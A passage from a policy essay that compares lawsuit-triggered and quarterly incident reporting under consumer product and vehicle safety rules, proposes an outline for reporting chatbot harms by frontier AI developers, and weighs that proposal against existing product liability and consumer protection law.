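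FOX6's *Product safety warning system concerns* reported that the Commission rarely learns of lawsuits this way and had cited only two companies in 25 years for failing to report them. The station partly blamed the length of lawsuits, which often last more than two years. But the regulation counts a suit in the period when it ends, so a five-year case still counts. Long lawsuits mainly delay reporting, because the Commission hears nothing until the third one ends. The low number of citations could reflect good compliance, weak enforcement or few products with three such suits.

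Federal vehicle rules require manufacturers to report information much earlier. Under the early warning system of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), manufacturers report claims and notices about deaths and injuries, along with the numbers of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* lists the aggregate reports as quarterly. Smaller manufacturers have lighter reporting duties, but all must report claims about deaths.

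Manufacturers count complaints separately for each of 22 systems or components, with further codes for fires and rollovers. If one complaint involves both the brakes and a fire, *49 C.F.R. Subpart C* requires the manufacturer to count it under both. This avoids an argument over the main cause, but adding up the counts for each code will count some complaints twice.

The manufacturer also reports how many vehicles it made, so officials can calculate rates. They won't be able to do that with California's and Oregon's counts of crisis referrals by chatbots.

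Collecting these figures doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. General Motors recalled millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, after selling some of them for about a decade and filing early warning reports for most of that time. An AI regulator would need staff who can examine the counts and demand the records behind them.

### An outline for AI

Section 37 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, because it applies to consumer products that are "articles", and a chatbot is closer to a service. Its list of grievous injuries also says little about mental illness, although a long hospital stay would qualify. A new statute could combine the automatic trigger of Section 37 with the regular counts of the vehicle rules:

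1. Every quarter, a large frontier developer reports the number of complaints and legal claims it received about harm from its models, sorted by kind of harm and apparent cause, with the number of users of each service.
2. It lists each claim that a model contributed to a death.
3. Within 30 days, it sends a fuller report if at least three claims from separate incidents within any 24 months allege death or grievous injury with a similar apparent cause. Grievous injury includes a psychiatric emergency that requires hospital care.
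4. Legal claims include lawsuits, demands for arbitration and written demands for compensation, so early settlements and arbitration clauses don't hide them.
5. Claims about successive versions of a model count together unless the developer shows that it removed the apparent cause.
6. A report is not an admission of liability, and the developer can dispute any claim in it.

The third item counts claims when people make them, which could trigger a report years earlier than Section 37 would. It also counts baseless claims, since almost anyone can file a lawsuit. Counting them seems acceptable for requiring a report, but not for imposing a fine or ordering a model's withdrawal.

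OpenAI has so many users that it would probably owe a fuller report almost as soon as the law took effect, and regulators would learn more from its quarterly rates. The trigger would be more useful for smaller developers.

If 60 users killed or seriously injured themselves over a year and only six of them or their families made claims, the developer would have to report after the third claim. It could not truthfully tell the regulator that it was unaware of such cases. The developer could also count claims without monitoring private conversations, which it would have to do to measure the share of users in distress.

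The outline would do little about the 60,000 frauds. If one victim in 1,000 complained to the developer, the quarterly reports would show 60 complaints over the year and $1.2 million in losses. Most victims would complain to their banks instead, so regulators would still need figures from banks and the police.

### The case for relying on existing law

Product liability does not require harm to reach a yearly total or a hundred victims. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill, by Tsalidis, would make this clear for AI. It treats a harmful output as the product of the model "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen". A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The developer would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behavior for at least six years, and a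 court could hold missing records against it.

The bill doesn't remove foreseeability entirely. A failure-to-warn claim still requires a risk that the developer knew or should have known about. Plaintiffs must also show proximate cause, and courts often ask at that stage whether someone else's crime was foreseeable. The bill relies on a state's existing product liability law, which, like the ARCH Act, may not cover stolen money.

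Consumer protection law can reach further, because an attorney general can sue over a deceptive practice without proving that each customer was injured. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The state's law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, so the order implies at least five million of them. Courts were adding up small violations under consumer law long before anyone proposed a cumulative threshold for AI. Meta has said it will appeal, and a higher court may well reduce the amount.

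Lawsuits can also change a product for everyone. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly all the states for up to $18 billion over ten years and agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the figure at $17.1 billion. A frontier law with a narrow definition of catastrophe would have produced neither the payment nor the limits. This is strong evidence against creating a new liability threshold for harm that existing law can punish.

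The lawsuits are weaker evidence against reporting because they came so late. Kaley started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she was 20 when the jury decided her case. The main opioid settlements came more than 20 years after Purdue began selling OxyContin. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, which also slows the development of legal rules. Settlements are often confidential, so a regulator may learn little from them about how a product caused harm.

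Individual lawsuits also leave out people with small losses, people who don't know a model was involved and people who can't find a lawyer. Attorneys general can sue on behalf of some of these people, but they too need information about where harm is occurring. The opioid cases depended on shipment records that companies had been sending to the government for years before anyone sued. Chatbot developers have no comparable duty to report harmful conversations.

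Under a reporting law, product liability would still compensate victims and consumer law would still punish deception. The advantage of reporting is speed, which matters more for AI than for most products because companies replace models quickly. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months, long enough for seven quarterly reports. Ten months after OpenAI withdrew it, no jury appears to have decided whether it was defective.
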